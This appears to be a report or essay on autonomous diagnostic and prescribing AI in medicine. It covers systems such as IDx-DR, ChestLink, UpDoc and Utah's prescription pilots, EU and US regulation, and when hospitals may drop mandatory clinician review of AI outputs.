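In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the result. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software checks for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. The patient goes to an eye specialist if the software finds it or if the photographs are too poor to analyse. Otherwise, she comes back in 12 months. The authorization covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

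Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software at ten primary care sites. An expert reading centre set the reference standard by grading more detailed images than the software received. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 people who did not have it.

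Many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, so the alternative to software with a 13% miss rate is often no examination. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to the software or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the software group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

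Emanuel listed payment among the things autonomous care still lacks, but that may be changing for retinal AI. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes rules Medicare proposed in July 2026 that would move 21 kinds of software service, including retinal imaging AI, to a separate payment track. The firm warns that a fee for each use could encourage clinics to overuse such software, because it is expensive to build but each additional use costs almost nothing.

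ChestLink, made by Oxipit, reports chest X-rays by itself when it rates them as almost certainly normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that argues against fully autonomous medicine, credits ChestLink with a sensitivity of 99.9% and with reporting 36.4% of normal X-rays by itself. The Danish study it cites, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), gave lower figures. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and cleared 28% of normal ones. It would have spared radiologists only about 8% of the reading, because most of the 1,529 patients had abnormal X-rays. That share would be higher in a clinic with healthier patients.

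The hospitals' radiology reports had mentioned an abnormality in about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. Radiologists sometimes leave out old scars and other findings that they think don't matter, so ChestLink's much higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it is safer. Because the study used stored images, it also could not show what happens to patients whom the software clears.

In parts of Britain's health service, an AI system called DERM assesses photographs, taken through a magnifying lens, of moles or patches of skin from people whose general practitioners have urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. Suspicious lesions go to a dermatologist, but some hospitals discharge patients with benign results without a dermatologist looking at the pictures. In May 2025, NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the health service collects more evidence. NICE estimated that the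 software could roughly halve the number of these referrals dermatologists have to see, and it wanted better evidence for people with black or brown skin.

IDx-DR, ChestLink and DERM refer positive results to a human, and only their negative results take effect without review. A specialist can correct a false positive at the next appointment, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may not have one, so safety depends mostly on sensitivity. This is why ChestLink's developers accept that it will send most normal X-rays to a radiologist. IDx-DR misses a larger share of patients with disease, which is easier to accept because retinopathy usually worsens slowly and the patient should return within a year, whereas a missed melanoma may become dangerous sooner.

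### Bleeding in the brain in Hong Kong

All 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong have software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The departments handle about 170,000 such scans a year, according to the AI company Harrison.ai in *Improving Quality of Care for 100% Hong Kong Public Accident & Emergency*. Emergency physicians still interpret the scans with the software's help, so this is large-scale hybrid care, not autonomous diagnosis.

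*Deep Learning Model–Assisted Brain Computed Tomography Interpretation for Intracranial Haemorrhage* (Ling, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) measured deaths, which few studies of medical AI do. It compared patients with intracranial bleeding before and after the software was introduced. The share who died within 30 days fell from 20.4% to 18.3%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 0.86 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.98).

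The software may have saved lives, but this was not a randomized trial, and patients reached neurosurgery no sooner than before. Mortality could instead have fallen because the software found small bleeds that physicians used to miss. If it added 11 or 12 patients with mild bleeds, all of whom survived, to every 100 that physicians were already finding, mortality would fall by the same amount without any change in treatment. Adjustment removes this problem only if it fully accounts for how severe each bleed was. Other care in Hong Kong may also have improved over the same period.

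### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

A clinician can also approve a rule once and leave the software to apply it. In UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. She also decides what should happen if the patient's blood sugar falls too low. The patient reports his readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates his dose. No one approves the individual doses, but they can't exceed the maximum the clinician set.

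The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and that the company announced this in June 2026. The company describes it as the first cleared medical software to use large language models that talk to patients. Fixed rules, rather than the language models, appear to set the insulin dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a conversation service that talks with the patient, and says that any later change must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same readings always give the same dose. A misunderstanding could still be dangerous, for instance if the software recorded a spoken reading of 115 as 150.

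The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin device, based on software documentation and usability tests. UpDoc did not have to show that patients do better with it, and the application contained no clinical studies. Digital Health Insights connects the product to the successful 2023 trial of voice-based insulin dosing, which is encouraging, but the product may not be the same as the system in the trial. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, which relies on UpDoc's press release, Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health are running pilots.

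### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah lets companies apply for a temporary waiver of state rules so that it can study their AI. The first medical waiver went to Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A physician has had to approve every renewal so far. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that this was still the case. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the pilot in January 2026 as AI renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement".

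The software asks patients about side effects and changes in health, checks for drug interactions, and passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal shortly afterwards, and in the third, a physician checks a random sample. In this report's terms, the pilot would begin with a human in the loop and end with autonomous decisions that a physician audits.

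The Department wrote that response because 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked it to suspend the pilot. It refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it does little to address the third, which was what worried the board. The state later tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the pilot, one of them flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can itself cause a dangerous one.

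TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and the physician wanted more information | 65 |
| AI referred the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

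The 65 matter most because in the third phase most of those prescriptions would go straight to a pharmacist. Not all of them are errors. A physician who wants a blood test before renewing a tablet may have spotted a failing kidney or may just be careful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, which has an interest in the pilot advancing.

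After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. The disagreements that Doctronic had analysed by then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, though outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. These findings are reassuring about a system backed by a physician, but they are much too thin to support the claim by one of Doctronic's founders, quoted in Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

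A newer pilot comes closer to autonomous diagnosis. Since October 5, 2026, adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne have been able to photograph their faces with a Nolla Health app that scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit usually costs $150 to $300. The app must refer anyone who is pregnant, has severe acne or has another reason not to use the drugs.

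Two physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they go out. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of them each month. Nolla advances to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no patient it should have referred. Doctronic's 91%, by its own measure, would fall short of the 95% requirement.

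How strict the second condition is depends on how many such patients are among the first 100. If only five are pregnant or otherwise unsuitable, Nolla can pass by recognising those five. If one prescription in 500 were dangerous, there would be about an 82% chance that the first 100 included none. The state's best protection is probably the choice of disease, because the usual side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling.

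Utah has also approved August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, whose software assigns diagnosis codes for pelvic floor problems from a questionnaire and drafts home exercises. Physical therapists review the exercise plans at first. In these pilots, every AI prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even in phases where the physician may never see the prescription. This puts the physician close to the position Elish and Lawton warned about.

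### What the working systems share

The systems that act alone have narrow tasks. IDx-DR is limited to one question about one disease, and ChestLink only identifies normal X-rays. Researchers can check the software's output against a more reliable standard, such as a reading centre's grades or a biopsy. The developers set a cautious threshold, and a human takes the next step whenever the software flags a definite or possible abnormality.

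UpDoc fits most of this description because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was right. Utah's pilots have narrow tasks but fit it less well, because their main standard is whether physicians agree with the software. Relying on that agreement hardly matters for a faded acne rash, but it would be a serious weakness for a disease that physicians often miss.

These systems show that a health service can safely remove a clinician's approval from some tightly defined tasks, but none of them conducts a consultation like the one with the tired woman. Emanuel's forecast for 2030 needs evidence from AI that handles patients before anyone has identified the clinical question.

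### Approval of each case or the power to intervene

European law mostly requires that people be able to intervene. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article doesn't require the overseer to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. Legislators did require approval of each case for remote biometric identification, where generally no one may act on a match until two people have separately verified it, but they did not require it for diagnosis.

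Under the EU AI Act, diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk if it needs outside certification as a medical device. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027, to uses the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients.

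The EU's data protection law comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If such a decision relies on health data, the patient must explicitly consent, or a law must permit it for reasons of substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. A hospital could therefore let software clear the X-ray of the man with the cough, as long as he agreed and someone could look again if he objected. Britain loosened its version of these rules in 2025 but kept tighter limits for health data.

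A clinician's signature may not be enough to take a hospital's use of AI outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review doesn't count. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a radiologist who has two minutes for each X-ray and nearly always accepts the software's reading.

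In the United States, the FDA has no general rule that a clinician must approve an AI's output. It authorizes each device for a stated use, such as acting alone for IDx-DR or following a clinician's plan for UpDoc. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the recommendations themselves. Programs that analyse medical images or advise patients directly do not qualify for this exemption.

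Under this exemption, a developer whose software suggests diagnoses to physicians and gives its reasons may have to prove much less than one whose software acts alone, because the law treats the physician's judgement as the safeguard. The experiments on human review suggest that physicians will miss many of the software's errors and add a few of their own. It would be more consistent to ask developers for evidence of how accurate the physician and the software are together.

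The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's waiver covers only state enforcement, so the state could not protect companies if a future FDA decided to intervene.

Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with laws on how far clinicians may use AI in care, and the laws vary in what they reserve for humans. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, which keeps a human in the loop. Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan it produces. In California, a health insurer needs a licensed clinician's decision to refuse care as medically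 unnecessary, but not to approve payment. California's law resembles the diagnostic systems already in use, because it requires a human only for the answer that lawmakers thought more dangerous.

### Licensing software as a practitioner

Some people want to regulate autonomous AI less like a device and more like a doctor. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs as a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework for AI.

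The idea has some appeal. Device regulation works well for software that grades retinal images, because the FDA can say exactly what the software is for. A system that can discuss any symptom has no fixed list of uses. Medical boards deal with a similar problem in clinicians by testing them, supervising them, limiting what they may do and disciplining them. Utah's phases already look a little like the training of a junior doctor, whose supervisor checks all her work at first and only a sample later.

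In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) wants AI to have a defined scope of practice, evidence from prospective clinical studies and the ability to recognise when a case needs a human. He also wants liability to be clear. He expects narrow uses to spread in the coming years and broad autonomous prescribing to take perhaps a decade. According to HealthDay, John Whyte of the AMA told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet very high standards, just as humans do, and that he doesn't think it can. His position is compatible with licensing AI if the test is rigorous and it is possible for some software to pass.

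But examinations work for doctors partly because examiners can assume many abilities they don't test. A graduate who answers questions about meningitis correctly can almost certainly also tell when a patient is joking or a chart belongs to someone else. Software may pass the same examination and fail at either task, so a board would have to test for mistakes it has never had to look for in a person.

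Software also changes faster than people do. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially alters an AI system after a health service has accepted it and nobody examines the new version as closely as the first. A licensing board would have to decide whether an updated model was still the one it had licensed. One way to handle this is to agree on changes in advance, as the FDA did when it cleared UpDoc. It accepted a list of permitted changes, such as adding newly approved insulins, and the tests each change must pass. Such a list is easy to write for an insulin calculator but much harder for a language model, because retraining may alter the model's answers on any subject.

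When a medical board suspends a careless doctor, her patients need another doctor. Suspending an AI that a whole state relied on would stop its mistakes in every clinic at once, but every clinic would also immediately need someone else to see its patients.

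## When human review may be dropped and when keeping it is wrong

Even where a health service can safely drop a clinician's approval, it doesn't follow that it has to, or that a hospital wrongs its patients by having a radiologist approve every X-ray. People who argue about this often run together three judgements:

- Removing the reviewer is permitted, so a hospital does nothing wrong if it lets the software's answers take effect by themselves.
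- Removing the reviewer is required, so a hospital does something wrong unless it stops her review.
- Keeping the reviewer can't be justified to the patients her review harms. One of them could ask why the hospital kept her, and it would have no good answer.

Suppose software misses the same number of cancers with or without a radiologist's approval, and she has time to spare. The hospital may drop her review or keep it, because nobody is worse off either way. Now suppose she is so busy that approval takes a month, and a man's cancer spreads while his X-ray waits. He has a serious complaint, but the hospital could fix the delay by hiring a second radiologist or by sending her only the uncertain images. It has to drop her review only if no such fix would work and the law lets the software act alone. If the law forbids that, his complaint is against the lawmakers.

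Berz makes a similar distinction for individual doctors, asking separately when they may, must and must not rely on AI. Evidence that software is as good as a radiologist can show that a hospital may drop the radiologist's review, but it isn't enough to show that keeping the review is wrong.

### Taking the radiologist out of a spinal scan

Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, build their argument on one example. Lumbar spinal stenosis is a narrowing of the spaces for nerves in the lower back. It can be disabling but doesn't kill. Spine AI, which a Singapore team including one of the paper's authors developed, measures the narrowing on MRI scans. Muyskens and colleagues divide a patient's care into seven steps:

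1. The patient visits a clinician.
2. Staff scan the spine.
3. The reader marks out the anatomy on the scan.
4. The reader grades the narrowing at each location.
5. The reader makes the diagnosis.
6. A clinician judges how the condition is likely to develop.
7. A clinician recommends treatment.

They would automate only the "radiological sub-loop", which runs from the scan to the diagnosis. No radiologist would supervise the software or check its readings in parallel, but a surgeon would still look at the scan before deciding whether to operate. They think this is permissible if three criteria hold:

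- The software does the task at least as well as human experts.
- An error carries little risk for patients.
- Patients gain a lot from the speed, accuracy and lower cost of automation.

They also think it matters that the task isn't essentially human. Measuring spines is repetitive, and patients often never meet the radiologist who does it.

Spine AI performed about as well as specialist radiologists. With its help, radiologists needed about three minutes for a report instead of ten. Singapore does about 67,000 of these scans a year, so the saving would be around 7,800 hours, worth up to 780,000 Singapore dollars. But a radiologist still approved every report. Removing that review would save at most the remaining three minutes per report, or about 3,350 hours a year, so Singapore could get most of the benefit while keeping the radiologist.

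The argument for dropping human review is much stronger in countries with few radiologists. Patients there can wait months for a diagnosis and may lose income as well as health. Some scans are never read, and for those patients a machine's reading would be the only one they get. Muyskens and colleagues call these delays and unread scans the opportunity cost of insisting on a human.

Their main safeguard is the surgeon, who is supposed to catch mistakes, but they admit that poorer countries may lack surgeons too. They also say much more about false alarms than about missed cases, and a patient whom the software wrongly clears may never reach a surgeon. A radiologist might notice a tumour that software measuring only narrowing would not report. These are good reasons to keep a radiologist where one is available, but requiring one doesn't help a patient whose scan nobody will read.

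### Why low risk is the wrong test for grave illness

The low-risk criterion excludes the diseases for which better accuracy would save the most lives. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly infection. Software alone misses 50 of them, and software with a mandatory reviewer misses 70. If one in five missed patients dies, 10 people die without the reviewer and 14 with one. If the same figures applied to knee arthritis, mandatory review would leave 20 more people in pain for longer. The criterion would let a hospital drop review for arthritis but not for the infection, where dropping it would save four lives.

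A missed infection is equally deadly whether or not a clinician approved the result, so its severity alone is no reason to keep human review. The hospital needs to know whether there is less total harm with or without review, counting both how many errors occur and how severe they are.

Muyskens and colleagues come close to accepting this. They cite a Hong Kong trial of automated detection of bleeding in the brain, a much riskier condition than stenosis, and write that steeper trade-offs can make automation more urgent. This is hard to square with their demand for low risk. (The software that Hong Kong's emergency departments now use assists physicians and doesn't replace them.)

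The criterion makes more sense as protection against bad measurement. If the software in the example misses 90 infections instead of 50, 18 people will die without the reviewer. So hospitals should start with back and knee problems and demand larger tests before they let software diagnose deadly diseases alone. Once those tests are done, the severity of the disease is no longer a reason to give patients the less accurate diagnosis.

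Muyskens and colleagues mostly argue that a hospital may remove the radiologist. They call doing so "morally permissible and even desirable" and say that needless insistence on humans can cause indirect harm, but they don't argue that a hospital wrongs anyone by keeping her.

### A right to have a human check

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that every diagnostic system should have a human override, so that a patient or clinician can have a professional review the output before anyone acts on it. They write that a system without one falls short of responsible practice "regardless of the system's technical performance".

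One of Brown and Yamoah's examples is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays in places without a radiologist. An early study there found an AUC of 0.84. They report that nobody tells patients that software read their X-ray, and that patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software wrongly clears a man with active tuberculosis, he goes home untreated and may infect his family. Brown and Yamoah find similar gaps in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia and in health chatbots on mobile phones in Ghana.

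Their rule requires less than a human in the loop, because a person has to review a case only when the patient asks. Suppose a clinic X-rays 2,000 people a month and a careful reading takes five minutes. A radiologist would need 167 hours a month to approve every image. If 2% of patients asked for a review, she would need less than three and a half hours.

Even that may be impossible where the nearest radiologist is several days away. Taken literally, the rule would then forbid a screening programme that finds most of the district's tuberculosis. Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses and want research on whether such overrides are feasible in poorly resourced clinics. In the meantime, a clinic could order a sputum test for everyone the software flags, which would be more informative than a second look at the X-ray. It could also store the X-rays of people the software clears and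 review them later.

The human's answer also shouldn't automatically override the AI's, since a patient who persuades a less accurate radiologist to dismiss a correct warning is worse off than they would have been without the review.

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) instead calls for human intervention when a decision is high-risk or irreversible. This is sensible for an operation, which can't be undone, but for a diagnosis it has the same weakness as the low-risk criterion, since knowing the stakes doesn't help us judge whether the clinician or the software is more likely to be right.

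*Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, an interview study, takes the stricter view that professionals must always validate AI-assisted diagnoses, partly because many models rely on data from richer countries. One participant described a model with 99% accuracy that was of little use in practice. The risk of poor local performance is a strong reason to test software locally, but a weak reason to require human approval of every case. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed clinicians have little time for careful oversight, and that they are most rushed where funding is lowest. Requiring approval of every case would therefore depend most on reviewers in the places where they have the least time.

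### AI that supports a doctor's reasoning

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that software should help doctors think instead of giving them a finished conclusion. It could, for instance, set out several options with the likely consequences of each.

Their example is sepsis in children. Its definition depends partly on whether a doctor suspects an infection, which in practice means whether the doctor ordered a test for one. Software trained on hospital records may therefore learn when doctors worry as well as which children are infected. A single set of readings can also mislead, because two children can have identical readings at noon when one is almost ready to go home and the other will soon need intensive care. Nurses in neonatal units have recognised infected babies before the blood results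 were known, without being able to say how. Researchers later identified the cues the nurses were using and taught them to other staff.

But this doesn't show that doctors handle sepsis well. Sokol and colleagues cite some estimates that more than 98% of newborns given antibiotics for suspected sepsis don't need them or receive them for too long. Sepsis is hard for everyone to diagnose, and a hospital would still have to compare the results.

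They also make an exception for "structured" tasks, which have one best answer, and accept automating them in settings that don't change unexpectedly. They count software that detects diabetic eye disease among AI's successes, but warn that such self-contained tasks don't represent most of medicine. The American College of Physicians makes no such exception in its position, quoted in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that AI "should not replace physician decision-making".

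Sokol and colleagues do not favor mandatory approval either. They object to reducing doctors to accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendations, and to moving experts from meaningful decisions into frustrating supervision. Both objections apply to the job of a radiologist who signs 240 AI readings a day.

### Letting autonomy grow in stages

Several writers would let AI do more as evidence about it accumulates. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, the AI answers queries and drafts reports, and a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, the AI plans and carries out the work, and a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At the highest, it runs the whole process and calls a human only for exceptions. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) also ties AI's autonomy to evidence,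 but rules out full autonomy however good the evidence becomes.

Licensing would turn these stages into law. Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI should pass examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" in selected health systems, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. A hospital could withdraw permission for any task the AI did badly. While the AI's licence was restricted, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for errors. As the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk tasks, liability would move to the developer, so clinicians would not be blamed for decisions they no longer controlled.

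Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether physicians will improve on AI, but in April 2026 they and the health economist Alon Bergman published a proposal to license AI. In an interview about the plan in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Bergman imagines a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its work. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone. It would have to renew the licence every year or two and hand serious cases to a human. Bergman argues that AI that only helps existing clinicians can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

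The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), an advocacy group's model bill, would base the rules on the AI's role and the severity of the condition. It also says that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. That is a good principle, but it should apply equally to the interests of companies selling AI. Owens reported that in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI somewhat as regulators assess physicians.

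Stages are a good way to decide when a hospital may give software more responsibility. They are less useful for deciding when a hospital must stop supervising it, and if supervision can never end, it may go on harming patients after it has stopped helping them. Even temporary supervision can do harm. In the earlier example, reviewing a 97% accurate system led to 17 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which would be 85 fewer over 5,000 supervised patients.

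A hospital could avoid much of this by first running the software without showing clinicians its answers. Clinicians would diagnose patients as usual, and the hospital would later compare their diagnoses and the software's with what the patients turned out to have. No patient would get worse care than before, and the hospital would learn how the software performs on its own patients.

### When a hospital can no longer justify mandatory review

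None of these writers sets out when keeping a mandatory reviewer becomes unjustifiable to patients. Combining their arguments with the evidence on human review gives four conditions:

- In a fair comparison in the setting where it will be used, AI alone does better than clinicians.
- Mandatory review makes results worse or delays care enough to harm patients.
- The hospital can get the reviewer's other contributions in another way.
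- Patients who want a human can have one without harming others.

It is necessary to compare the software with clinicians working alone because review can go badly for more than one reason. If clinicians alone do better than the software, a hospital should respond to bad results from the combination by letting clinicians decide and using the software less.

Ranji would object that better scores may not mean better care. The same doubt applies to mandatory review, which also needs evidence that patients do better with it. Bergman calls local testing "nonnegotiable". A hospital that changes its software or starts serving different patients should restore its safeguards until it has repeated the test.

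Defenders of human review can also argue that the hospital should try to fix harmful review before abolishing it. The hospital could give the clinician more time, send her fewer cases or require a second opinion before she cancels a warning. It should try such changes if they can work soon, but patients shouldn't have to endure harmful review because a better version might exist someday. Even if her review lowers accuracy, that alone doesn't show that keeping it is wrong, since she may still prevent the worst errors.

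Delay can make review harmful even when it improves accuracy. Suppose 100 people have tuberculosis. Software finds 90 at once, and the other 10 go untreated for a year until they are much sicker. With a reviewer, the clinic finds 92, but everyone waits six weeks for a result. The patients spend a total of 520 weeks untreated without the reviewer and 968 with her, because 92 people wait six weeks and eight wait a year. Her review reduces the total only if it takes less than about eight days. The version of AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues tested could have this problem, because patients hear no diagnosis until a physician authorises it.

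Reviewers also explain errors, report faults and add facts the software doesn't have. Other staff can do most of this if the hospital keeps good records. The ability to diagnose without the software is much harder to replace. Froomkin and colleagues expect that if software took over a specialty such as radiology, demand for its specialists could eventually fall close to zero, and students who care about pay would avoid it. Bressman adds the risk of "never-skilling", in which young clinicians never learn to do the work. If the software failed ten years later, a hospital that wanted to restore human review would first have to find people able to do it.

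The best argument for keeping humans in the loop is that they may have to work without the machine, but approving its answers is poor practice for that. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year and a radiologist can read 10,000. Instead of ten radiologists who approve everything, it could keep one to read a random tenth without seeing the software's answers. Patients would still get the software's result promptly, and any disagreement would lead to another look. The radiologist would stay in practice, and the hospital would have an independent check on the software.

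If the software failed, though, she could read only a tenth of the images. That might cover the most urgent ones, but the hospital would need a second system or outside help for the rest. Other hospitals can lend radiologists only while they still have some. If each hospital made a reasonable decision to cut its staff, the country could be left with no one to fall back on. A national health service should prevent this by paying for enough training posts and independent readings. If it hasn't, a hospital has a reason to keep more radiologists, but it should give them work that doesn't make current patients' diagnoses worse.

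Finally, a shortage may make it impossible to offer a human to everyone who wants one without harming others. If that alone justified mandatory review, the wishes of a few patients would make the service slower or less accurate for everyone. Those patients keep their right to refuse AI. Their disappointment counts against dropping mandatory review, but the hospital has to weigh it against the harm that review does to everyone else.

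A hospital that meets all these conditions may still have to keep the reviewer because, as epocrates notes, payment, regulatory and liability rules assume a clinician is involved. The people who wrote those rules then owe an explanation to the patients this review harms.

### Eye screening where there is no specialist

Suppose a rural clinic photographs the eyes of 1,000 people with diabetes each year, and 100 of them have retinopathy that needs attention. The only specialist visits occasionally and has time to approve 400 of the results. If every result needs her approval, 600 people get no result, including about 60 with the disease. Software as accurate as IDx-DR was in its American trial would find about 52 of those 60.

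If the system read all 1,000 sets of photographs, it would flag about 171 people, roughly half of them wrongly. The specialist could use her visits to examine those people instead of approving photographs of healthy eyes. A nurse could explain the results, and the clinic could store the photographs so that patients who wanted a human reading could ask for one at the specialist's next visit. This arrangement would give patients much of the protection Brown and Yamoah want.

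Local results still matter, because the American figures may not hold here. Brown and Yamoah cite a study in Zambia in which an AI system detected retinopathy acceptably well. Patients must also be able to get treatment, since telling someone that she is going blind does her little good if nobody can treat her. If the software passes a local test and flagged patients can get treatment, the clinic may drop mandatory approval, and it couldn't justify keeping it to the 52 people whose disease would then go undiscovered. If specialists in the capital offered to read every photograph within a day, the answer could change, and the clinic would have to test whether their approval improved the results.

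### Chest pain in the emergency department

Most people with chest pain would probably share John Whyte's reluctance to rely on a language model, but they would also want to be diagnosed by whichever is less likely to miss a heart attack, the doctor or the model.

The evidence doesn't yet show that AI is the safer choice in an emergency department, because the Boston studies either used written records or left out emergencies. The department would also need physicians ready for patients about whom the AI declines to give advice, as it sometimes did even with the simple complaints that Sensible Medicine discusses. Besides approving a diagnosis, a physician at the bedside examines the patient and may have to restart the patient's heart.

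A hospital therefore should not yet let software alone send people with chest pain home, but it could reasonably let software move someone up the queue without approval. If a 58-year-old mentions pain spreading to his jaw, the software can alert a nurse at once, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of her time. The hospital would have to limit these alerts, because if the software marks 20 of 30 waiting people as urgent, the sickest will wait behind many of the others.

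If large trials in emergency departments show that AI alone misses fewer heart attacks than physicians using AI, the seriousness of a heart attack will no longer be a reason to require physicians to approve the AI's diagnoses. The hospital would still need physicians to treat patients, and it would be foolish to stop them from reporting what they see.

### Telling a patient that he has cancer

By the time someone tells the man with the cough that he has lung cancer, the biopsy has settled the diagnosis. The person who tells him isn't reviewing the diagnosis, so her effect on accuracy is irrelevant. A hospital could let software diagnose him without human approval and still owe him a conversation with a person about the result.

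*Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* recommends that clinicians keep final responsibility for judgement in palliative care, though it acknowledges that human oversight doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate. Lantos, by contrast, found chatbots better than humans at understanding what was going on, and predicts that AI will counsel patients and discuss their prognosis while physicians carry out procedures. He admits that this depends on whether other people's experience is like his.

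The conversation often involves choices that have no single right answer. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. An AI recommends palliative care because more chemotherapy has little benefit and a high risk of harm. The side effects of the treatment he wants might kill him. A more accurate diagnosis wouldn't settle the choice. The patient needs to understand what he is choosing, and many people in his position would want to talk it through with another person.

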